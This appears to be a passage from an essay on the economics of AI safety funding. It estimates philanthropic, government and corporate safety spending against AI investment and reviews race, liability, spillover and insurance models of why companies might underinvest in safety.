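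ChinaTalk predicts that the total will go well beyond $1 billion in 2027, after companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Many of their employees own shares and care about the risks of AI, and a public listing would let them sell the shares and donate the proceeds. The prediction depends on when the companies list, what the shares are worth and how much employees donate, so it is much less certain than the estimate for current giving.

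Much of this money may go to politics. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich employees to spend heavily on changing American AI policy, but thinks only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to use the money. He cites a draft federal law that would have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing agency, while overriding many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements attacking one of the bill's sponsors over the state laws. A donation towards such advertisements could easily count as AI safety philanthropy, although it pays for no research.

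### Government money for safety

Governments now fund some of the largest safety organisations. An opinion column in Mint describes the UK's AI Security Institute as the best-funded agency in the world for testing advanced models, with an annual budget of about £66 million (nearly $90 million). The column says the equivalent American agency gets $10 million a year. Neither agency existed in 2022, so their budgets shouldn't be compared with the $100 billion for that year.

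Mint also mentions £240 million that the institute received from the British government in 2025. That is three to four times its annual budget, so it probably covers several years. If so, adding it to the annual budget would count the same money twice.

McAleese's headcount put the British institute at 50 full-time equivalents, which would make its £66 million budget £1.3 million per person. That seems too much for salaries alone, so either the institute has more researchers than he thought or much of its budget goes on compute and outside work. Multiplying headcounts by a typical salary can therefore give a figure well below what an organisation spends.

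Public research councils also fund some safety research, but the amount depends on what counts as safety. In 2023 and 2024 the US National Science Foundation committed $10 million a year to a programme on the safety of machine-learning systems, a quarter of it provided by Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Britain's research funding agency announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, in subjects that included health, agriculture, defence, and responsible and trustworthy AI. Some, but not all, of that sum should count as safety funding, but the announcement doesn't give the number of students who would work on safety.

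### Why China has almost no safety philanthropy

China has 539 billionaires, and one or two of them could finance a sizeable safety field. Yet ChinaTalk reports that independent AI safety organisations there have almost no money. It attributes this more to China's charity rules than to a lack of interest in AI risk.

China's 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wants private donors to support services such as schools and hospitals, and is wary of independent groups with their own agendas. Donors mostly give to these safe causes. In 2023, health received 37% of Chinese donations and education 25%. Total giving was also small that year, at about $21 billion compared with $557 billion in the United States.

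Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. A second law from 2016 requires overseas non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and puts the public-security authorities in charge of the system. Many Chinese non-profits had been getting 80% to 90% of their money from abroad, but in the years after the law they came to get 80% to 90% of it within China.

Safety research in China therefore takes place mostly in state-backed institutions that also do other work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a safety programme and produced about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on frontier safety, but it also develops its own language models. China's counterpart to the AI Security Institute, launched in 2025, is a network of people already employed elsewhere and has no separate budget. A total of safety grants would include almost nothing for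 China, even though Tsinghua University ranks near the top of ETO's count of safety articles. The absence of philanthropy is good evidence that independent Chinese researchers are short of money, but it is a poor measure of how much safety research the country does.

### The ratio for 2022

At $1 million each per year, 100 researchers would cost $100 million, a thousandth of $100 billion. A reasonable figure for a university or non-profit is $300,000 a year, which allows $150,000 for salary and the same amount for taxes, benefits, offices and computing. At that rate, 100 researchers would cost $30 million a year, or about $1 for every $3,300 of private investment.

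The table gives this ratio and eight others. The safety side is 100 researchers, Open Philanthropy's grants, or the 400 people in McAleese's count and the 80,000 Hours estimate. The development side is private investment in generative AI, all private investment in AI, or the latest figure for total corporate investment. Each cell gives the number of development dollars for each dollar on safety.

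| Safety spending in 2022 | Generative AI (about $3 billion) | Private investment (about $100 billion) | Corporate investment ($253 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers ($30 million) | 100 | 3,300 | 8,400 |
| Open Philanthropy's grants ($73 million) | 41 | 1,370 | 3,500 |
| 400 people ($120 million) | 25 | 830 | 2,100 |

The choice of development figure matters more than the choice of safety figure. Using 400 people instead of 100 researchers changes the ratio by a factor of four, while using corporate investment instead of generative AI investment changes it by a factor of more than 80. The generative AI column is closest to what people worried about advanced AI have in mind, but it understates development spending because it leaves out companies such as Google. The corporate column is the least useful because so much of it is spending on buying existing companies.

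Each safety figure also leaves something out. The count of 100 researchers is narrow and excludes policy staff. Open Philanthropy's $73 million excludes other donors, and using the $115 million from all four funders would give a ratio of 1 to 870 against $100 billion. The count of 400 people is the most complete of the three figures, but the assumed cost of $300,000 per person is too low for those at AI companies. Adding the cost of these 400 people to the grants would count some of the money twice, because the grants pay many of their salaries.

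The largest gap is in what companies spend on safety. Multiplying the size of each safety team by about twice the typical salary gave an estimate of about $32 million in 2023 for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a small London company, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. But this assumed that the four companies had between 25 and 95 safety staff in total, while the State of AI Report had counted 300 at large laboratories in 2022. At $600,000 each, which is about right for OpenAI or Anthropic, 300 people would cost $180 million a year.

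If $180 million is right, companies spent more on safety in 2022 than all four philanthropic funders combined. Adding the $115 million in grants gives $295 million, or about $1 for every $340 of private investment. Companies' actual safety spending could be higher if safety teams used a lot of compute, or much lower if the 300 included people working mainly on products. A ratio based only on grants is therefore weak evidence of whether the private sector spends too little, because it leaves out what companies spend.

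The ratio of philanthropic funding to private investment has changed little since 2022, because both have grown several times over. ChinaTalk's range of $250 million to $600 million for Western philanthropy amounts to $1 for every $570 to $1,380 of private investment in 2025. But a much larger share of investment now goes to generative AI, and philanthropic funding has fallen far behind that part. The $115 million of 2022 was about $1 for every $26 invested in generative AI, while the top of ChinaTalk's range is $1 for every $285 invested in 2025.

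### Stuart Russell's ratio of 1 to 10,000

People often repeat a more extreme figure, that the world spends $10,000 on developing AI for every dollar it spends on safety. They usually credit it to Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded the Berkeley centre for human-compatible AI. If development spending is $100 billion, that ratio puts safety spending at $10 million. Open Philanthropy alone gave more than seven times that to AI safety in 2022, so the figure can't cover all safety spending.

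Ten million dollars matches some public budgets. The National Science Foundation's safety programme was that size in 2023 and 2024, and Mint gives the same figure for the American testing agency's annual budget. If Russell had such a budget in mind, his ratio compares public spending on safety with private spending on development. It would then be a reasonable criticism of the US government for spending very little on making a fast-growing technology safe, but it would not show that companies spend too little, because the safety figure would include no company money.

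Counting Open Philanthropy's share of the National Science Foundation programme as private would lower the ratio of public money to private investment further, to about 1 to 13,000. Including other countries now raises it. The British and American testing agencies together receive nearly $100 million a year, which is about 1 to 3,500 of private investment in 2025. The ratio therefore depends heavily on whether it covers the United States or the world.

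### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

All these ratios assume that we can tell which organisations count as safety organisations. Including or excluding a single company, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., can change them a lot. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 to build "a safe superintelligence", an AI system that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a report by The Economist that puts the company's total funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia.

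The AI Index would count this money as private investment in AI, and so as spending on development. But it could also count as safety funding, because safety is the company's declared purpose. Spread over two years, $8 billion is $4 billion a year, about seven times the top of ChinaTalk's range for all Western safety philanthropy.

Suppose philanthropy is $425 million a year, the middle of that range, and private investment is $344.7 billion. The ratio is then 1 to about 810. Counting $4 billion of that investment as safety funding instead of development funding changes the ratio to 1 to 77 and increases safety's share more than tenfold, even though the number of researchers and experiments stays the same.

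Neither way of counting the company seems right. It says it intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead, so by its own account it does both. Even its safety research could make a more powerful system reliable enough to use. The company has also raised $8 billion but not necessarily spent it. Nobody could divide the total sensibly unless the company published its spending by type of work, and even then some of that work would be hard to classify.

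Anthropic's 2022 funding round poses the same problem. The AI Index put the $580 million round on the development side, but by Hogarth and Benaich's count, 42% of Anthropic's staff had worked on alignment the year before. The same percentage of the round would be $244 million, more than three times Open Philanthropy's grants for 2022. The share spent on alignment was probably smaller, because a company that trains large models also spends heavily on compute. But even a tenth of the round would be $58 million, nearly twice the assumed cost of the 100 researchers.

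## Why companies might invest too little in safety

A small share of spending on safety can still be enough, so the argument that companies underinvest depends on their incentives. It usually combines five claims: much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company, rivals can use the company's safety findings without paying, the company loses market share if it delays, the harm may come years after the profits, and a company cannot lose more than it owns. Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and they apply to different companies and different kinds of harm.

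### Harm to people outside the company

When someone uses an AI system to make a sexual image of a woman without her consent, the price of the system doesn't include the harm to her. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives such images as an example of a typical market failure. It adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

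Liability law is meant to correct this. If a company expects to pay for all the harm it causes, preventing $1 million of harm saves it $1 million, so it has as much reason to prevent harm as society does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* states that this holds only if companies are rational and well informed, courts work properly, and there are no other market failures.

AI companies don't meet these conditions well. Suppose a criminal uses a customer-service app to write malicious software. One company trained the model, another adapted it and a third built the app. The victim would have to show whose choices led to the attack, mostly without seeing how each company had managed the risk. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing law is adequate, and the spread of AI agents that act with little human oversight adds to their doubt.

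Liability matters less when the victims are customers, because customers can leave. In Tsoy's model, businesses that build on a language model will pay more for a safer one, which gives its provider a reason to invest in safety. A company whose chatbot gives bad tax advice will probably lose business, but it may lose none if its model helps a stranger attack a power station. Harm to outsiders is therefore a strong reason to expect underinvestment in preventing misuse and large accidents, but a weak one for ordinary product faults.

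One company's accident can also harm its rivals. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, damaged public trust in every company that ran a reactor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that a similar AI accident would hurt the whole industry's reputation. The company responsible would bear only part of that loss, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident, even counting only the harm to the industry.

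### Safety findings that rivals can use

Suppose a method for detecting deceptive models costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five laboratories. Together they would gain $20 million, but none would pay for it alone. Whoever developed it would also have to pay the full cost before knowing whether it works.

Capability research has spillovers too. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI's effects on the economy, assumes that AI research in general has spillovers. So spillovers may explain why companies spend too little on safety research, but they don't show that companies spend too little on it relative to capability research.

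To compare the two, suppose that a company has stopped at the point where one more dollar on either kind of research would earn it exactly one dollar. Let *e*<sub>S</sub> be what a dollar of safety research brings everyone else, and *e*<sub>C</sub> what a dollar of capability research brings them. Society gets 1 + *e*<sub>S</sub> from the safety dollar and 1 + *e*<sub>C</sub> from the capability dollar. Moving a dollar from capability to safety helps only if

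*e*<sub>S</sub> > *e*<sub>C</sub>.

If *e*<sub>S</sub> is $2 and *e*<sub>C</sub> is $3, the company spends too little on both, and moving money to safety would make things worse.

Safety research is more underfunded than capability research only if *e*<sub>C</sub> is smaller. The most plausible reason it would be smaller is that capability research also endangers outsiders. If a new training method brings outsiders $3 of benefits but $2 of added risk, *e*<sub>C</sub> is only $1, and the next dollar should go to safety research. Without such harm, spillovers give no particular reason to favour safety.

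Companies also have more reason to share the safety findings they already have than findings that improve their products. A company that gives away a better training method helps its competitors take its customers. Giving away a method for preventing accidents may protect the company, because a rival's accident could damage the whole industry. Each company would still prefer that someone else paid for the next safety finding.

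Free-riding sometimes makes companies more cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models companies deciding when to release an AI product whose safety is uncertain. A company may wait to learn from its rivals' experience without running the risk itself, and too few companies may then enter the market. Companies in the model may also race to release products too early, because the first to enter has an advantage. Such a race is more likely when their technologies are similar. "Too few" and "too early" are relative to what would maximise the companies' joint profit, so they don't account for harm to the public.

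### The cost of delay

A company that spends three more months testing a model gives its rivals more time to release theirs. This delay could be expensive, as Bengio (2025) explains in the first *International AI Safety Report*. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, but answering a question with it costs perhaps a few cents. The leading company can therefore serve a very large market cheaply, and the company in second place may be left with little. This tempts companies to skip some tests if doing so would put them in the lead.

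The market for AI models has not worked quite like that so far. ChatGPT came first, yet Google and Anthropic have since built large businesses on competing models. A company that expects to catch up later loses less by being careful now. The people who worry most about races are usually thinking instead of a system so powerful that whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage. Nobody can observe whether such a prize exists until someone wins it, but companies may race for it anyway.

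Safety research also need not cause much delay. A company can hire 50 more safety researchers without postponing any release, but they will need compute that the company could have used for other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. In the model, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. Doubling the safety share to 10% by taking compute from capability research would leave capability research with a tenth less compute and slow it by about 5%. Taking the compute from customers instead would not slow capability research, but the company would lose sales.

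These shares are assumptions for a scenario, but they give an idea of the size of the trade-off. A 5% slowdown would matter a great deal to a company two weeks ahead of its nearest rival and hardly at all to one a year ahead. The wish to avoid delay therefore explains hurried testing in a close race better than it explains a permanently small research budget.

### A race in which safety costs speed

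*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave an early mathematical version of the argument. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *m* and chooses a safety level *q* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *q* and otherwise causes a disaster.

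A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *h*, where *h* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. At *h* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *h* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*m*. Winning is worth *q* × *h* more to it than losing, so it gains *d* × *q* × *h*/*m*. But it had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case the lower safety level costs it *d*. The expected loss is *d*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when

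*q* = *m* / (*h* × *n*),

unless this is above 1, in which case every team chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *q*.

More teams and more hostility increase the danger. A larger *m* reduces it, because the teams then differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins. The table gives the chance of disaster when *m* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas. It includes the case in which all the teams know one another's capabilities, where the strongest team always wins but takes more risks when the second-strongest team is close behind.

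| | *h* = 1, capabilities unknown | *h* = 1, capabilities public | *h* = 0.5, capabilities unknown | *h* = 0.5, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

Rivalry alone is enough to produce this result. It doesn't depend on limited liability or on harm to outsiders, since a disaster leaves the winning team with nothing. Cutting safety also gains the teams nothing as a group, because if they all chose complete safety, each would still have the same chance of winning and there would be no disasters.

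That conclusion follows partly from the model's assumptions about safety. In the model, the only downside of precautions for a team is that it may fall behind in the race, and society loses nothing if AI arrives later. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure diseases would count that delay as a harm and accept some risk to avoid it. The model also covers only precautions that a team takes on its own project, which other teams can't copy. It is therefore better at explaining why companies might take too few precautions than why they might spend too little on research that everyone could use.

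### A race in which safety costs resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to addressing budgets. It models companies that compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and must divide limited resources between speed and safety. A company that spends more on safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, but its AGI arrives later, so it is less likely to be first.

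If the same total resources are split among more companies, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. According to Gan, either companies or a planner can choose how to divide resources between speed and safety in the model. A planner who controlled all the resources would choose differently from companies, because it gains nothing when one company overtakes another and so has no reason to spend resources on speed that only changes who wins.

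Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size below which a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI, and above which companies keep racing even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Dziuda's explanation, reported by her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

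Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Four identical companies are racing for a $10 billion prize, and a catastrophe would cost each of them $30 billion. The chance of catastrophe is 32% if all four race and 30% if one drops out. A company that drops out has an expected loss of 30% of $30 billion, or $9 billion. If it stays, its expected loss from catastrophe is $9.6 billion, but it also has a one-in-four chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, which is worth $1.7 billion. Its net expected loss is $7.9 billion, so it stays. The other three reason the same way, and each company loses $7.9 billion on average in a race that none of them would want to start.

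In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on the critical market size. UChicago Harris explains that, with only a few competitors, extra resources can improve safety because companies spend some of them on it. The model therefore doesn't imply that cutting companies' resources would make them safer. A company can also make the race safer by committing to a slower pace, if its rivals believe the commitment. The researchers think this could explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in development, because a rule that binds every company removes the penalty for being careful.

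Companies might slow down without a rule requiring it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximising companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Both pause to let safety catch up when they are level with each other and only a little ahead of what is safe, but they race when they are far ahead of it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews this and other models, notes that the companies can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough.

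This is a serious objection to the idea that competition always leads to recklessness. But it depends on each company seeing what the other does, since hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, hidden capabilities make everyone safer. The results differ because the teams in that paper choose their precautions once, while the companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can react to each other, and a company that can't see whether its rival has paused has little reason to pause itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that safety knowledge improves by itself, so it can show when companies would wait for safety research, but not whether they would pay for it.

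### Late harms and early profits

A company can sell a new model this year, while the worst harm from it, or from the more powerful models it leads to, may come much later. According to Bengio, economic theory suggests that companies underinvest in preventing harm when the consequences are a long way off, and uncertainty about the harm makes it hard to work out how much they should spend.

The effect of discounting depends on how far off the loss is. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats a loss of $100 million in 30 years as equivalent to a loss of about $6 million today. A government that discounts at 3% would put it at $41 million, seven times as much. For a loss in five years, the company's figure is $62 million and the government's is $86 million, only 1.4 times as much. Someone who expects dangerous AI within five years therefore can't attribute much underinvestment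 to discounting.

Investors in AI also seem patient. Many have paid high prices for companies that lose money now but may earn large profits in the 2030s. Investors who look that far ahead for profits should also be able to take the risk of accidents into account.

But investors take an accident into account only if they expect to lose money from it. An early investor may sell before the accident happens, and an executive whose bonus depends on this year's revenue may have left by then. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that a company's decisions can be distorted by managers' interest in short-term profits and by overconfidence, which it describes as common in a young industry with many start-ups. An overconfident founder may neglect safety even if he cares about the distant future, because he thinks the accident won't happen to him.

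*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes three reasons companies race: they discount the future, ignore harm to others, and compete for the prize. These reasons call for different remedies. For example, an agreement among rivals to slow down would end the contest between them, but each company would still discount the future and ignore harm to outsiders.

### A company cannot lose more than it owns

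Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.9%. Society's expected loss falls by 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million, which is ten times the project's cost.

Now suppose the company that could carry out the project is worth $5 billion. If the accident happened, the law would let the victims take everything the company owned, but not the shareholders' houses or savings, so the owners can lose at most $5 billion. The project saves them at most 0.1% of that, or $5 million, so they decline to spend $10 million on it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, since it can't pay what a court might order.

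A company worth $1 trillion, however, could pay the whole $100 billion. If it expected the courts to make it do so, the project would save it $100 million, and it would be willing to spend $10 million. Alphabet is worth more than $1 trillion, so limited liability can't explain why Google would underinvest in preventing an accident of this size.

The company might still decline the project if it doesn't expect to pay for most of the harm. It breaks even if it expects to pay $10 billion for the harm. If the victims could prove their case for less than a tenth of the damage, or if the law didn't compensate most of their losses, the project would cost the company more than it saved. This is again the problem of harm to third parties, which making companies richer doesn't solve.

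The limit on what owners can lose matters again if the accident is large enough. Suppose the accident would cost $20 trillion. Cutting its chance by 0.1 percentage points is worth $20 billion to society, but at most $1 billion to the company. The company would still pay for a $10 million project. It would turn down a $2 billion project with the same effect, even though society would get back ten times the cost.

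| Worth of company | Size of accident | Gain to society | Largest gain to company | Most the company would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $100 billion | $100 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion, courts charge 5% | $100 billion | $100 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $1 trillion | $20 trillion | $20 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

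A company's value includes the profits it expects to make, so a successful developer has a great deal to lose if it fails. The limit therefore matters less for the largest companies than it did for the start-ups of 2022. But large companies may expect governments to rescue them. Bengio describes the worry that hospitals, banks and other critical services will come to depend on a few AI developers, which governments will then protect from failure. If the government would pay $95 billion of the $100 billion in damages to keep the trillion-dollar company running, the project would save the company only $5 million, the same as it would save the small company. Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether the prospect of a bailout makes companies reckless.

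### What the evidence from other industries can show

Most of the case so far is theoretical. Bengio's 2025 Safety Report, the work of 96 experts, says that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking". From economic theory and studies of other industries, it concludes that companies tend to underinvest in safety in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects (each new user makes a product more valuable to the others). The report calls these findings a "cause for concern", but notes that the risk of damaging their reputations by releasing risky models could also give companies a reason to invest in safety.

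One of its examples is early commercial aviation, in which airlines had to spend heavily to buy and maintain aircraft. Some airlines with thin profit margins cut corners on safety to keep fares low. The source is *Fear of Flying?*, a 1992 article by the economist Nancy Rose.

The comparison between airlines and AI companies is only partly convincing. Struggling airlines cut corners because they were short of money, whereas the leading AI companies can raise billions of dollars and are under pressure to move fast. Airlines also have stronger reasons to be safe, because a crash kills their own customers, everybody hears of it, and investigators can usually find the cause. An AI company has less to fear from the market or the courts if its model harms strangers in ways that nobody can trace, so the comparison understates the problem of harm to outsiders.

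Airlines also operate under government safety rules. The United States stopped controlling air fares and routes in 1978, which greatly increased competition, but the accident rate kept falling. Safety can evidently improve under competition when a regulator enforces minimum standards. This is a reason to doubt that competition always makes products dangerous, but it offers little reassurance about an industry in which most safety measures are voluntary.

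The report also cites a 2022 study by Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi of whether competition in world trade has led countries to lower their labour standards. This is a weaker comparison for AI companies, because governments set labour standards for all the employers in a country, whereas each AI company decides its own safety budget. It is more relevant to Bengio and colleagues' concern in the 2026 report that countries may hold back safety measures if they think others are not adopting them. Neither the airline case nor the labour case concerns research. An airline that skips an engine inspection saves money on its own aircraft, while an AI company that cancels a research project may also deprive its rivals of the results.

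*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment closer to AI, in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development immediately brought faster progress and more money, but the person who chose it also accumulated risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that participants' early choices, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind led to unsafe development, and that attitudes to risk alone could not explain it.

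Participants in the experiment bore the risks they took, so the result suggests that rivalry can encourage unsafe choices even without harm to outsiders. This fits the mechanism in *Racing to the Precipice*. But each participant played a game against one opponent, while a company has directors, lawyers and insurers who may restrain it and investors who may push it to go faster. The experiment makes the psychology of a race more believable, but it doesn't measure how much any company spends on safety.

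The 2026 Safety Report is hardly more definite than the first. Bengio and colleagues write that companies which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", for instance by losing market share to less cautious rivals while they test a model. They add that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted the same safety measures, although there is little evidence of how well these work in the long run. Voluntary measures are hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic race models, in which nobody takes any precautions, but are compatible with a milder version in which companies do some safety work and stop too soon.

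### Insurance that pays for shared research

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a remedy for several of these problems. Governments would require the few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover all of them, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research.

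In the accident example, suppose that each developer must carry $20 billion of insurance. Cutting the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $20 million, so it would gain from spending $10 million on the project that the $5 billion company turned down. If the findings lowered the risk by the same amount at five developers it insures, the insurer would save $100 million, so it would benefit from the sharing among rivals that discouraged each company from paying for the research.

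This explains the preference for a single insurer. If five insurers each covered one developer, an insurer that paid for the research would save $20 million, while its four competitors together saved $80 million without contributing. To win customers, competing insurers might also charge too little, as some have in other industries.

The insurance would have to be compulsory because a company worth $5 billion has little reason to buy $20 billion of cover. Three quarters of it would compensate victims whom the company could not have paid anyway. Trout would also bar companies from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that a company sets up to insure only itself. A captive would have no other developers to share the research with and would be unlikely to challenge its owner.

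Insurance can make companies less careful, since someone else will pay for the damage. An insurer can counter this by making the company pay part of each loss, charging riskier companies more, inspecting their work and refusing to cover those that ignore its standards. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the carelessness it encourages. Some insurers have funded safety research and enforced strict codes, while others have settled for superficial checks or helped customers hide information.

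Insurance is harder to price for AI than for cars or houses. A car insurer sees thousands of accidents a year and can soon tell whether a new brake reduces claims. An insurer of AI catastrophes might go decades without a claim, so it would have to rely on experts to judge whether a research project had cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points or not at all. A mutual has another problem, because the developers that own it would have a say in the standards it applied to them.

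A government could fund the same research by taxing developers and giving the money to universities. An insurer would have a stronger incentive to choose useful projects because it would lose money on useless ones, but only if accidents were frequent enough for the losses to show. Its incentive would also be limited by the amount of its cover. With $20 billion of cover per developer, it would gain no more from preventing a $20 trillion accident than from preventing a $20 billion one, and no policy could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that left no survivors. Compulsory insurance could therefore pay for research on very large but survivable accidents, while research on the most extreme risks would still need money from governments, donors or companies that volunteered it.

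## Why companies invest in safety at all

AI companies already pay for some safety research, mostly without a law or an insurer forcing them to. Part of the reason is that they sell more when they fix faults that put customers off. A bank won't connect a chatbot to its accounts if the chatbot tells one customer another's balance, and a software firm won't keep paying for a coding agent that deletes its files. A company that fixes such faults also avoids lawsuits and fines, at least where victims can show who was responsible.

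*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts the commercial motives for safety research into reputation, regulation and usefulness. Regulation can lead companies to do research with wider benefits. For example, many governments were considering rules that would require companies to explain important decisions made by AI systems, and the methods needed for this might also help engineers prevent accidents. Usefulness is a motive when research makes a model both safer and better at its job.

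Reputation affects hiring as well as sales. Delaney and colleagues expect a company with a good reputation for safety to attract the best researchers more easily. If a company with a bad reputation had to pay each of 1,000 researchers an extra $50,000 a year, it would spend an extra $50 million a year. That would be enough to employ 83 safety researchers at $600,000 each, about as many as McAleese counted at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together. The real size of the effect is unknown. Applicants and customers judge by what they can see, so a company gains more from safety work it can publicise than from equally useful work it can't.

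Some safety spending seems to have no commercial motive. Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's team on the safety of very advanced AI. In December 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the company had paid for such a team since before he joined, with money it "didn't really need to spend". Shah has an interest in making his employer look good, but if he is right, the team depends on the convictions of the people who run the company. Delaney and colleagues note that the founders of all three leading companies wanted to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but that profit may count for more as the stakes grow.

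### A market model of safety investment

Tsoy models a language-model provider and its business customers to show how far the profit motive alone could drive investment in safety. Suppose the customers are competing travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider loses nothing directly.

In the model, the provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over an access fee. Next, each agency decides how much safety training to add using its own data. Finally, the agencies compete by choosing how much to sell. Everyone maximises profit and anticipates how the others will act in later steps.

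Safety training here means collecting examples of good behaviour and training the model on them. Let *k* be the number of examples an agency collects and *n* the number the provider collects. The provider's examples are less relevant to travel, so they are worth only *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup> of the agency's own, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. At *ρ* = ½, a million of the provider's examples are worth 1,000 of the agency's. The agency's cost per booking is

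*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>*β*</sup>.

Here *a* is the cost that would remain after perfect training, *b* is the extra cost of accidents before any additional safety training, and *β* measures how quickly that extra cost falls as the number of examples grows.

Each example costs the agency *λ*. Let *A* be the profit it loses for each dollar added to its cost per booking. The agency goes on collecting until the next example saves only as much as it costs, which happens when

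*k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup> = (*β* × *b* × *A* / *λ*)<sup>1/(1 + *β*)</sup>.

An agency wants more safety training if accidents are expensive, if higher costs greatly reduce its profit, or if training examples are cheap. If the provider's training already reaches the level the agency wants, the agency adds none.

Suppose accidents would cost an agency $40 million in profit without additional training, doubling the training halves this loss (*β* = 1), and each example costs $10. The formula then gives a total of 2,000 examples. If the provider's million examples are worth 1,000 of the agency's own, the agency collects 1,000 more.

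A safer model saves the agency money, and the provider gets part of that saving through the access fee they negotiate. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the fee is a fixed subscription, each dollar saved raises the fee by 50 cents. The provider ignores the other 50 cents, so it does too little training. With *ρ* = ½, it collects only a quarter of the examples that would be best for the industry, assuming the agencies do some training of their own either way. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more training, but they negotiate their fees separately, so the provider doesn't do it.

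As long as the agencies do some training themselves, each makes up the provider's shortfall and still reaches 2,000 examples, so the chatbots are no less safe. But every agency wastes effort repeating work the provider could have done once for all of them. The chatbots end up less safe if the best plan would have been for the provider to train the model beyond what any agency would choose for itself.

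### What competition does in the model

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. This benefits the agency but brings the industry no new customers. Competing agencies therefore do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Tsoy also compares their choice with the level that is best for market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus the benefit consumers get from what they buy. The table gives these levels for each agency, calculated from the paper's formulas, with the amount that two competing agencies choose set at 100. It assumes that *β* = 1, that the agencies do some of the training themselves, and that they offer similar services (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1).

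| Number of agencies | Level the agencies choose | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 107 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 | 73 |
| 10 | 62 | 24 | 53 |

Five competing agencies choose almost twice as much safety training as a cartel maximizing their joint profit would, and slightly more than would be best for market welfare. But adding competitors can reduce safety training. Five agencies choose less than two would, because each has a smaller business to protect. With enough agencies the total may rise again, because the provider does more when its training benefits so many customers.

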